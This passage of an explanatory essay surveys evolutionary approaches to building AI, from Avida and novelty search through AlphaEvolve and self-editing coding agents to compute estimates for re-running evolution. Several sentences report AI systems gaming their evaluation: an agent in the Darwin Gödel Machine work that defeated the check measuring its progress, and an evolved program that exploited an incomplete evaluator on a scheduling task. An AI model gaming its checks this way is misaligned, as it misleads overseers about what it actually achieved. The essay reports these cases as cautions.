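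A sceptic could object that the experimenters made success more likely by choosing a complex function that can be built from simpler useful ones. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a fair answer for biology, but an engineer would still need to know which simpler functions to reward. The experimenters knew that every logic function can be built from NANDs, so they could assign a reward to each one. Nobody has a similar list of rewards for the steps between a bacterium and a mathematician. Encouragingly, the list need not be perfect, since removing the rewards for one or two intermediate steps made little difference in the experiment.

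### Rewarding novelty

A search without a list of stepping stones can collect new behaviours in case some of them turn out to be stepping stones. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search does this by ignoring the goal and scoring each candidate on how much its behaviour differs from that of earlier candidates. In the maze, the behaviour could be where the robot ends up. The first robot to reach the dead end gets a high score, but later robots get very little for ending there, so the search spreads to other corridors and eventually reaches the exit.

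Novelty search has to compare behaviours rather than genomes, because a huge number of different neural networks make a robot fall over immediately. Clune imagines a simulated San Francisco where a robot scores by reaching places no earlier robot has visited. To keep scoring, its descendants would have to learn to walk, climb stairs, open doors and perhaps pick locks. Clune credits Lehman and Stanley with showing that novelty search can solve problems where searching for the goal itself fails because of local optima.

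Selecting for novelty still requires the designer to decide which differences count. In a maze, the robot's final position works well as a measure because the number of possible positions is limited. It is hard to name an equally good measure for thinking, since a system that produces a new string of nonsense each time is always novel. Clune doubts that novelty alone could reproduce the growth of complexity on Earth, because natural selection also favours the animals that are good at each way of life.

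Quality-diversity algorithms add that pressure. One of them, MAP-Elites, divides the possible solutions into types and keeps the best example of each, such as the fastest tall, thin robot and the fastest short, heavy one. If a changed copy of the tall robot is short and beats the fastest short one so far, it replaces that robot. This is called goal switching, and it lets a type stuck on a local optimum receive a better design from another type. Clune and his colleagues used the approach to let a damaged robot find a new way to walk within a minute or two.

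There is less evidence that novelty search produces candidates that adapt more easily afterwards. Lehman and Stanley found that it produced more compact networks, which they took as a sign of adaptability. Clune and his colleagues tested such networks on new tasks and found that the networks did not adapt any faster.

### Rivals as a source of harder problems

Candidates can also set problems for one another. In coevolution, two populations evolve together, and each is part of the other's environment. As one population improves, the other's task becomes harder without anyone rewriting the fitness function.

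In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) tried this in Avida by adding parasites. A host program had to perform at least one logic function to obtain resources, but harder functions earned nothing extra. A parasite could infect any host with which it shared a function, and it took 80% of the host's processing time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. The parasites had a similar effect to the graded rewards that Lenski and colleagues needed, which this experiment left out.

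In this world a complex function gives no general protection against simpler parasites, so an arms race doesn't easily explain why the hosts became more complex. Hosts mostly didn't cycle between dropping a function and taking it up again once the parasites had moved on, because many parasites could perform four or five functions and so could still infect types of host that had become rare. A host could only escape by finding a function that few parasites had, and those were increasingly the complex ones. When Zaman and colleagues kept just one mutant at each round, which removed this variety, the hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites.

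They also checked whether a difficult environment would have been enough by itself. In one test they froze the mix of parasites from halfway through the original run. In another they replayed the changes from an earlier run, so that the parasites changed but did not respond to the hosts. Both treatments produced more complex hosts than no parasites at all, but much less complex ones than coevolution. A difficult environment, even a changing one, was therefore less effective than opponents that adapted to the hosts.

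Self-play applies the same idea to a single learner, which practises against itself or earlier versions of itself. It produced very strong players of Go and the video game Dota. The best-known example of competition leading to unplanned skills is a 2019 OpenAI experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which small teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. Seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the barricade, and hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move. The agents were rewarded only according to whether the hiders stayed out of sight, not for using tools. Both teams were trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of competition than for that of evolutionary search.

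Clune objects that competition can teach agents only what their environment allows them to learn. However long agents play virtual football, he says, they will not learn to drive, write poetry or do science. He thinks these virtual worlds have failed to produce anything like the growth of complexity on Earth because their non-living part is fixed. The parasite experiment has a similar limit, since hosts that had evolved EQU had no harder function left to evolve.

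But the laws of physics were fixed on Earth too, and living creatures still kept making new things possible. In Clune's examples, gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs created one for the microbes that live inside them. So a fixed world may be enough if creatures can keep building new things in it. They can't do that on a football pitch, and a simulation detailed enough to allow it might need far more computing power than anyone has.

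### Evolving the environments as well

Clune proposes that the program should generate its own worlds, rather than have researchers look for one that is rich enough. This is one of the three "pillars" of his AI-generating algorithm. The other two are automated searches for network architectures and for learning algorithms.

By 2019, architecture search had produced networks that beat hand-designed ones on standard image tests. Work on learning algorithms was promising but needed a lot of computation. One of its better results was a network that had learned how to learn 600 small tasks in sequence without overwriting what it had learned from earlier ones. There had been very little work on generating environments, which Clune considered the hardest of the three.

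His group's first attempt was POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, in which every environment has its own agent. The environments are obstacle courses, described by a short list of numbers for the hilliness of the ground, the width of the gaps and the height of the tree stumps. The agents are neural networks that steer a walking robot. A run goes as follows:

1. The program starts with one easy course and trains one agent on it.
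2. Once the agent does well enough, the program copies the course and changes the numbers slightly.
3. It tries existing agents on the new course. If the course is too hard for all of them, or too easy for any of them, the program throws it away.
4. If the course passes, the program copies the agent that did best on it and trains the copy there. The original agent goes on training on the old course.
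5. From time to time the program makes new courses from any course whose agent has become good enough. It also tries agents on one another's courses, and an agent that beats the resident replaces it.

Step 3 deals with sparse scores, because at least one agent already makes progress on each new course. Step 5 deals with deceptive scores. Clune reports that agents often got stuck on their own course until an agent from another course was brought in and eventually did much better. A skill that looked like a detour on one course could be what another required.

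POET could only produce obstacle courses, though, because its list of numbers could not describe a door, a lake or a game of chess. Clune wants an encoding that could describe any learning environment, a property he calls "Darwin Complete". His candidate is a neural network that generates the training data or the world itself. In an early test, such a network learned to produce images for teaching a second network to read handwritten digits. The images were unrecognisable to people, but the second network learned four times faster from them than from real digits. He concedes that the range of environments such a flexible encoding could describe may be too large to search.

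A generator that can make anything also needs a way to tell good environments from bad ones. Clune proposes counting an environment as useful if agents trained in earlier environments learn it faster than agents starting from scratch, but still have something to learn. Suppose a beginner needs 1,000 attempts to master a new course. If an experienced agent needs 300, the course qualifies. If the experienced agent succeeds on its first attempt, the course is too easy. Guessing a random password is difficult but doesn't qualify, because an experienced agent would need as many attempts as a beginner.

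The proposal rules out a lot of pointless difficulty, but an endless series of slightly different obstacle courses might satisfy it. Judging each environment also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to train beginners as well as experienced agents. Clune offers the proposal only as a starting point and says he does not know what the right reward for the generator is. He also leaves open how to keep the generated worlds relevant to ours. An agent could become very capable in worlds that share nothing with ours, although he thinks a truly general intelligence could learn to communicate with us anyway.

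### Large worlds without a score

Another response is to drop the fitness function and let candidates live or die. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) did this on an unusually large scale in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their biggest world was a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells and held more than 60,000 agents at once. Each agent had its own neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights. Agents had to collect water, energy and "biomass", which they used to make offspring, and each offspring got a slightly altered copy of its parent's weights. A run usually lasted two million time steps, which took 10 to 14 hours on one graphics processor in the largest worlds.

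The clearest new behaviour appeared on a simulated beach. Early agents wandered out of the water, failed to find the way back and died on land. Their bodies piled up there, so food became scarce in the water and plentiful on the beach. In many runs, agents then evolved to walk inland, eat and return. Bejjani and colleagues ran each version of this world four times, with and without a sense that told agents which way they were facing:

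| World | Agents at the start | With compass: runs with inland foraging | With compass: runs that died out | Without compass: runs with inland foraging | Without compass: runs that died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

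Bejjani and colleagues compared four worlds of 512 by 512 with 64 worlds of 128 by 128, which have the same total area and the same number of starting agents. All four large worlds developed inland foraging and none died out, while many of the small ones collapsed. Size itself therefore helped, beyond the benefit of running the equivalent of many small worlds side by side. The researchers suggest that a larger population tries more mutations, and that a moderately successful type takes longer to spread across a big map, which leaves time for alternatives.

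In a separate ocean world, some agents had vision. In the largest version, populations with vision averaged about 63,000 agents, compared with 23,000 for those without. Sighted agents moved less, ate more and attacked less often, but about 73% of their attacks killed another agent, compared with 24% of blind agents' attacks.

Nobody programmed these adaptations, but they are modest. The agents had no memory, and their weights stayed fixed from birth to death, so evolution was not producing agents that could learn. Their networks could not grow, and the researchers supplied the senses that made the difference. In a larger set of beach runs, populations with a compass discovered inland foraging at about 35 times the rate of those without one, while a sixteenfold increase in area raised the rate about sixfold. In a typical run, once foragers had cleared the beach, the population remained largely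 stable for the rest of the two million steps.

Removing the score doesn't remove the designer's influence either, because the rules of the world determine which behaviours help agents survive and reproduce. When the researchers halved the damage from attacks, agents attacked much less and spent more time looking for food. Anyone who wants to evolve intelligence in such a world has to choose rules under which its advantages outweigh its disadvantages, which is a less direct version of the problem of writing a fitness function.

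### Has complexity kept growing?

The ultimate goal of these projects is open-ended evolution. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, describes it as a process that keeps producing new and increasingly complex results without settling down. Researchers do not fully agree on the definition, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), and have proposed two competing sets of measures.

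The choice of measure matters because random change alone can produce some growth in complexity. In the Avida experiment with parasites, the hosts without parasites also became slightly more complex, although complexity brought them no benefit. They had started with the simplest function that could keep them alive, so random change could only make them more complex. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould compared this to a drunkard who leaves a pub and ends up in the gutter because the pub's wall stops him from going the other way. A convincing case for open-ended evolution has to show that complexity grows more than this and keeps growing.

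*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) makes the boldest recent claim. It reports continuing adaptation and "unbounded complexity growth", meaning growth in the size of the patterns that copy themselves. Its world is a grid in which each cell is empty or holds one of 1,000 types of element, and a connected patch of filled cells counts as an individual. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any pattern into an effectively arbitrary number, scores each patch. The program repeatedly picks two patches and copies the higher-scoring one over the other, with mutations. Larger patches can take vastly more forms, so there is nearly always a better one to find.

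Size is a weak stand-in for complexity, and the program's method of choosing competitors also favors large patterns. It picks filled cells at random, so it picks a patch of 500 cells 500 times as often as a single cell. When Horiguchi and Sayama moved to much larger grids, size alone came to dominate in some runs, which they attribute partly to this bias. The patterns' only task is also to score well on an arbitrary rule, so a larger one is not more capable in any useful sense.

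Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, reports a more limited result from agents evolving in a simulated chemical medium with no fitness score. Evolution continued but hit a firm ceiling on complexity. Letting agents alter their surroundings by secreting chemicals did not raise the ceiling, but switching to an indirect encoding led to progressively more complex structures. If others can repeat this, the way a genome describes a body may matter as much as the world around it. So far this is a single preprint, and it measures the complexity of the agents' structures rather than their abilities.

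Larger worlds have not become the norm since the 2025 ecology. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), another world of evolving neural networks, has a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and its upkeep starts to rise once the population exceeds 800.

By some measures, complexity has grown for as long as the experimenters watched, but none of these worlds has produced creatures that keep acquiring new kinds of ability. In Avida, where researchers did measure ability, growth stopped at the hardest function on the list. Even where growth continues, it may be slow. In 2019 Alastair Channon reported that in Geb, his own artificial world, the complexity of the most complex individuals kept rising as he raised the limits on population and neural network size, but only in proportion to the logarithm of those limits. At that rate, each tenfold increase in the limits would add the same amount of complexity.

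## Evolution with language models proposing the changes

Avida and the other artificial worlds rely on random mutation, and most random changes to a working program break it or do nothing useful. Many newer searches use a language model to make the changes instead. The genome is ordinary source code, the model rewrites part of it, and the rest of the search stays much the same. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early example called Evolution through Large Models. In it, Joel Lehman, who co-invented novelty search, and his colleagues used models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators".

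### One cycle

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs a program and returns its score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, give the example of a program that trains an image classifier. One cycle goes like this:

1. The system draws a parent program from its archive, along with other programs that did well.
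2. It puts them all into a prompt with their scores and asks for an improvement. In the example, the parent's classifier gets 86.2% of images right and an earlier program's gets 79.6%.
3. A language model replies with edits. Here it remarks that the network has only three blocks of layers, adds three more, and switches to a training method that discourages large weights.
4. The system applies the edits to produce a child program.
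5. The evaluator runs the child, and the archive stores it with its score.

OpenEvolve is an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. It keeps its programs varied with a MAP-Elites archive and several "islands", which are separate populations that occasionally exchange programs (*AgenticEvolve*, 2026).

A language model's edits waste fewer trials than random ones, partly because more of the edited programs run. The model can also make several changes at once that only work together. Suppose an improvement needs three such changes. If random mutation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each change, it would make all three together about once in a billion trials, while a model with a 1 in 5 chance of making each would do so about once in 125. Random mutation would avoid needing a billion trials only if the changes could build up one at a time.

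The model can also use earlier results. In *Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies* (2024), models that proposed solutions to numerical problems did worse when the prompt left out the scores of earlier solutions.

But many edits still fail. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026) points out that models that design neural networks can propose layers that don't fit together, which wastes evaluations. According to *X-evolve* (2025), each model has biases that may trap the search in a local optimum early on. A call to a language model also takes far more computation than a random mutation, so using one is most worthwhile when testing a candidate takes a lot of computation too. AlphaEvolve needs so few candidates that Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours testing each one.

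### AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and used millions of model outputs. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines with thousands of outputs. They changed several things at once, including the models, the length of the prompts and the amount of feedback, so the comparison doesn't show which change reduced the number of outputs needed.

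AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The new method takes 48 and works for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve evolved a gradient-based search program, which then found the method. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

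Google also uses the system on its own computers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that an evolved scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another result sped up a key calculation in Gemini, Google's language model, by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips and credits it with a 30% reduction in one kind of error in DNA analysis. Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025). Anyone can check the mathematical constructions, but Google and its customers are the only source for most of the industrial figures.

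Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, tried to reduce the number of trials further. One of their rules for choosing parents gives each program the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(F − m))) × 1/(1 + N)

where F is the program's score, m is the median score, N is the number of offspring it already has, and λ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. A program with the median score starts with a weight of 1/2, which falls to 1/10 once it has four offspring. The search therefore returns to good programs that it has not yet explored much. A filter also compares each new program with the existing ones before running it. If the two are very similar, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful.

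ShinkaEvolve's main test was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It beat AlphaEvolve's arrangement within 150 evaluations, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. In another test, ShinkaEvolve took 75 generations to design a procedure for answering competition mathematics questions. In this procedure, three copies of a model solve the problem in different styles, three more calls criticise the solutions, and a last call combines them.

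These systems are hard to rank. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, reports that its own open-source system beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems at matched budgets.

### Agents that edit their own code

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which edits other programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) edits its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding problems instead.

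Each candidate is a coding agent, made up of a language model and code that gives the model tools and instructions. The model never changes. In each round, the program picks a parent agent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes one new feature, and adds it to its own code to create a new agent. The program keeps the new agent if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

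The search began with one simple agent and ran for 80 rounds over about two weeks. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages. The agents developed finer editing tools and started making several attempts at a problem, using a model to choose the best.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, and that most of the hard problems it checked had tests that reject correct answers. These faults cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the gain, since the same model powered the first agent and the best one. Better evidence of a real gain is that the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which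 it had never encountered, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The improvement also carried over to a newer model. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues removed two parts of the method, one at a time. When the original agent did all the editing, scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This suggests that better coding agents also make better editors, as the method assumes. When the program always edited the latest agent instead of drawing on an archive, one bad change could hold back all later ones. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their own parents, at rounds 4 and 56. Lenski and colleagues had similarly found harmful steps on the way to EQU.

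In a side experiment, one agent also raised its score by defeating the check that was meant to measure its progress.

A fixed benchmark can be exploited, and some tasks have no benchmark, so *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve as well. "Red Queen" refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The hosts and parasites in Avida adapted to each other in this way.

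The search runs in stages. During each stage, one evaluator, itself a language-model agent, scores all the candidates while other evaluators evolve. When the stage ends, another evaluator replaces the current one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as code changes already labelled as accepted or rejected. If one does, the program deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so it never compares scores from different evaluators.

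Iacob and colleagues tested this on the coding benchmark DeepSWE with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, at its low reasoning setting. The evolved agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks. A similar search with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0%, and Astra with a plain set of tools reached 68.8%. All the percentages for evolved agents are multiples of 1/28, which suggests a small test set, so the seven-point gap between the two searches may be a difference of only a few tasks.

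The method should matter most where no benchmark exists, as in writing scientific papers. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from writers that had evolved alongside their reviewers, against 21.8% for the baseline. This shows that the papers appealed to AI reviewers, but it doesn't establish that the science was good. Evolved reviewers can also be too lenient towards machine-written papers. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting papers that their predecessors had accepted.

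*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and isolates the evaluator. One agent can rewrite the search procedure, but no agent can see inside the evaluator or write its own scores. The paper reports a 26% relative improvement over the best of five earlier methods, averaged over two benchmarks.

### Does more evolution keep helping?

In *Position*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose an "evolution-scaling hypothesis" that the best performance a system can reach rises with the computation spent on evolving it. Part of this is true by definition, because a larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does. The important question is how much the extra computation improves performance.

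Lin and colleagues tested it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to complete tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the tasks, while a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, diagnosed its failures and improved its tools and notes. Haiku's success rate on 50 test tasks rose from 32% to 64%. Performance kept improving as they increased the number of improvement steps from 1 to 12, and was higher when larger models did the improving. When Sonnet 4.5 did the tasks itself, it had less room to improve, and its success rate rose from 86% to 90%, or two more tasks.

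Twelve steps on one small benchmark are weak evidence for a scaling law. The system also keeps only one version, which it changes when a proposed edit passes a set of checks. Because it has no population of competing candidates, the process is closer to software maintenance than to evolutionary search.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with stronger models, but FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. *X-evolve* compared six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters on a problem in graph theory and found little difference, except that one of the smallest could not follow the instructions reliably. It attributes this to the search depending more on the model's understanding of the prompt than on its prior knowledge. Stronger models may well help more on tasks that require long, original programs.

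### Comparing evolution with repeated sampling

A language model can produce good programs without evolution by starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. To show that evolution adds something, an experiment has to show it beating this baseline, and few do. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

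A group at IBM Research examined the problem in two papers in autumn 2026. In the first, *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each combination. Published comparisons usually rest on one to three runs, which the results show is risky. On Cloudcast, a task of planning data transfers at the lowest cost, the method that did worst in a typical run produced the best result out of 40. More steps often brought little benefit, and one method reached its best score on a scheduling task after 40 steps. The study includes repeated sampling only as a reference line.

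That best score, about four times any earlier result, turned out to be invalid. The evaluator did not check that schedules were complete, and the winning program exploited this by scheduling only one transaction in every hundred.

The second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), compares evolution directly with repeated sampling by counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An evolutionary step used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contains earlier programs, while a fresh attempt used about 4,000 to 6,000. An experiment that gives both methods the same number of attempts therefore gives evolution about six times the token budget.

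They drew 8,000 fresh programs for each task and compared evolution with repeated sampling at equal token budgets, after removing programs that cheated. The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best from repeated sampling, with the range across the three evolutionary methods.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
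| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM (scheduling work for language models) | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, their main model, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. It won the other three by 23 to 28%, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that this problem allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones.

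The abstract's claim that the evolutionary advantage "largely vanishes" is fair for GPT-5 mini but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where evolution won by at least 6% in all nine combinations. The title also overstates the role of tokens. Switching from equal attempts to equal tokens lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07 for GPT-5 mini, and from 1.31 to 1.30 for Gemini. The extra attempts this gave repeated sampling helped little because it had almost stopped improving. Removing solutions that cheated mattered more. On transaction scheduling, it cut one method's apparent advantage from fivefold to 2%.

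The comparison probably underestimates evolution in two ways. First, there were only enough fresh programs to compare the methods at about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' full budget, when those runs' scores were still rising. Second, an improvement that is small in percentage terms can be hard to achieve. On circle packing, the best results of the three evolutionary methods in the first paper differed by less than 0.5%, so a 4% improvement would matter to someone trying to set a record.

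### Whose intelligence is it?

In most of these systems, evolution searches through what a trained model can already do. With GPT-5 mini, fresh attempts without evolution came close to the evolved result on four tasks out of five. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% with o3-mini, so much of its ability depended on the model it ran on. The Red Queen agent running Astra at low reasoning effort did about as well as plain Astra at high effort, which scored 83.0%. In that case, the search had mostly found a way to perform similarly with less reasoning.

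People also contribute a good deal. Google DeepMind says it could set up most of its mathematical problems for AlphaEvolve within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system, reports that they spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Choosing a fitness function therefore remains a problem even when the search has an excellent source of mutations.

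Still, a model may be capable of reaching a result that it can't produce in one attempt. On most of the IBM tasks, drawing more samples had almost stopped helping, while building on earlier programs still helped. Human researchers also get further by revising their drafts than by starting again each time, though the drafts aren't the source of their intelligence. The selection loop improves what the model produces, but the general ability to read a program and think of a better one came from gradient descent on human writing.

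For evolution to be the source of that ability, the search would have to change the model itself. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) moves towards this by training the model on the search's results while the search runs, which worked better than FunSearch using the same model without that training. However, the changes to the model come from reinforcement learning rather than mutation and selection. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training programs and produce new models, which would be much closer to Clune's AI-generating algorithm, but they left this for later because training takes so much computation. Clune has since co-founded a company called Recursive, announced in May 2026. AlphaEvolve has already improved the training of the model that powers it, but the 1% saving came from doing the same arithmetic faster.

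## How much computation and luck evolution needed

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to produce human intelligence, with no language model to propose mutations. Estimates of the computation needed to repeat this differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), mainly because people disagree about what a computer would have to simulate. Most estimates also assume that one planet's worth of evolution is normally enough to produce general intelligence.

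### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom base their estimate on the fitness function, usually the part of an evolutionary search that takes the most computation. Scoring a candidate for intelligence would plausibly require simulating its brain as it develops, learns and thinks, so they count neurons rather than animals.

The estimate starts with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. Engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells, so the estimate leaves out most living things. About 5 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) are alive today, compared with 10¹⁹ insects.

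A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and a honeybee nearly a million, but many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly, a deliberately generous assumption, insects would have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom add a factor of ten for all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, and get 10²⁵. Before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, and they had less than a ten-millionth of these neurons.

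The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than real time, so the required speed is 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron in real time. Multiplying that speed by the 32 million seconds in a year gives the total number of operations.

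| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1,200,000 | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

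Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top of the range matches their inputs, but their lowest inputs multiply to 10³⁴. High-level models need two or three orders of magnitude less computation than the very simple neuron model. Subtracting three orders twice instead of once would give 10³¹, though the paper doesn't show the calculation.

The corrected figure supports their conclusion better than the printed one. They say that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap between the requirement and the fastest supercomputer of the time, which managed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At the rate they give, a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, a century adds about 15 orders of magnitude. That would just about reach the printed 10³¹ but fall a thousandfold short of the corrected 10³⁴.

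The last two rows of the table give the arithmetic needed to imitate a neuron's electrical behaviour, including any that doesn't affect what the neuron computes. Someone evolving an AI would use simple artificial units, so the lower totals are more relevant.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, using six quantities from biology for comparison. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. She gave it a weight of only 10%, and it is mainly a loose upper bound.

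Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes her derivation. She dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumes that our average ancestor over that time had about as much brain as a nematode, a tiny worm, which she puts at 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment. The total is

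10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

This is a total, so it should be compared with the last column of the table, where the lowest value is 3 × 10⁴¹. The two figures agree partly by coincidence. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra is in effect counting 3 × 10²³ neurons at about 33 FLOP/s each. Shulman and Bostrom count about thirty times as many neurons, but their lowest estimate of the computation per neuron is about a thirtieth of hers.

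### How far away is 10⁴¹?

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used to train an AI model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though companies have probably used more since. Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP is about 200 trillion times that estimate. If the computation used in the largest training run grows fivefold every year, it will reach 10⁴¹ FLOP around 2046.

That date depends almost entirely on the growth rate. If computation grows fivefold a year, each further thousandfold increase in the amount needed adds only about four years, so even the highest total in the table would be less than 40 years away. Fivefold growth comes from better chips, more chips, more money and longer runs. With a fixed budget and hardware improving only at Shulman and Bostrom's rate, closing the gap to 10⁴¹ would take about 96 years.

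The energy needed makes two more decades of such growth hard to believe. Today's AI chips do very roughly a trillion FLOP per joule, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10²⁹ joules, nearly 200 million times the energy people used in 2010. Better chips can reduce this a great deal, but by Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each FLOP erased a single bit, 10⁴¹ FLOP would still take more than half the energy people used in 2010, and on an ordinary chip each FLOP erases many bits.

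Cotra herself assumed much slower growth in the long run, with chip prices levelling off and spending on a training run limited to 1% of American GDP. On those assumptions, the evolution anchor doesn't give a 50% chance of affordable transformative AI until about 2090, according to meanderingmoose's blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*.

All these dates assume that someone would spend the world's largest computing budget on an evolutionary search instead of gradient descent. Few people now expect such a search to be necessary. Cotra's overall forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that date no longer seems plausible because most current forecasts are earlier.

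### What the neuron counts leave out

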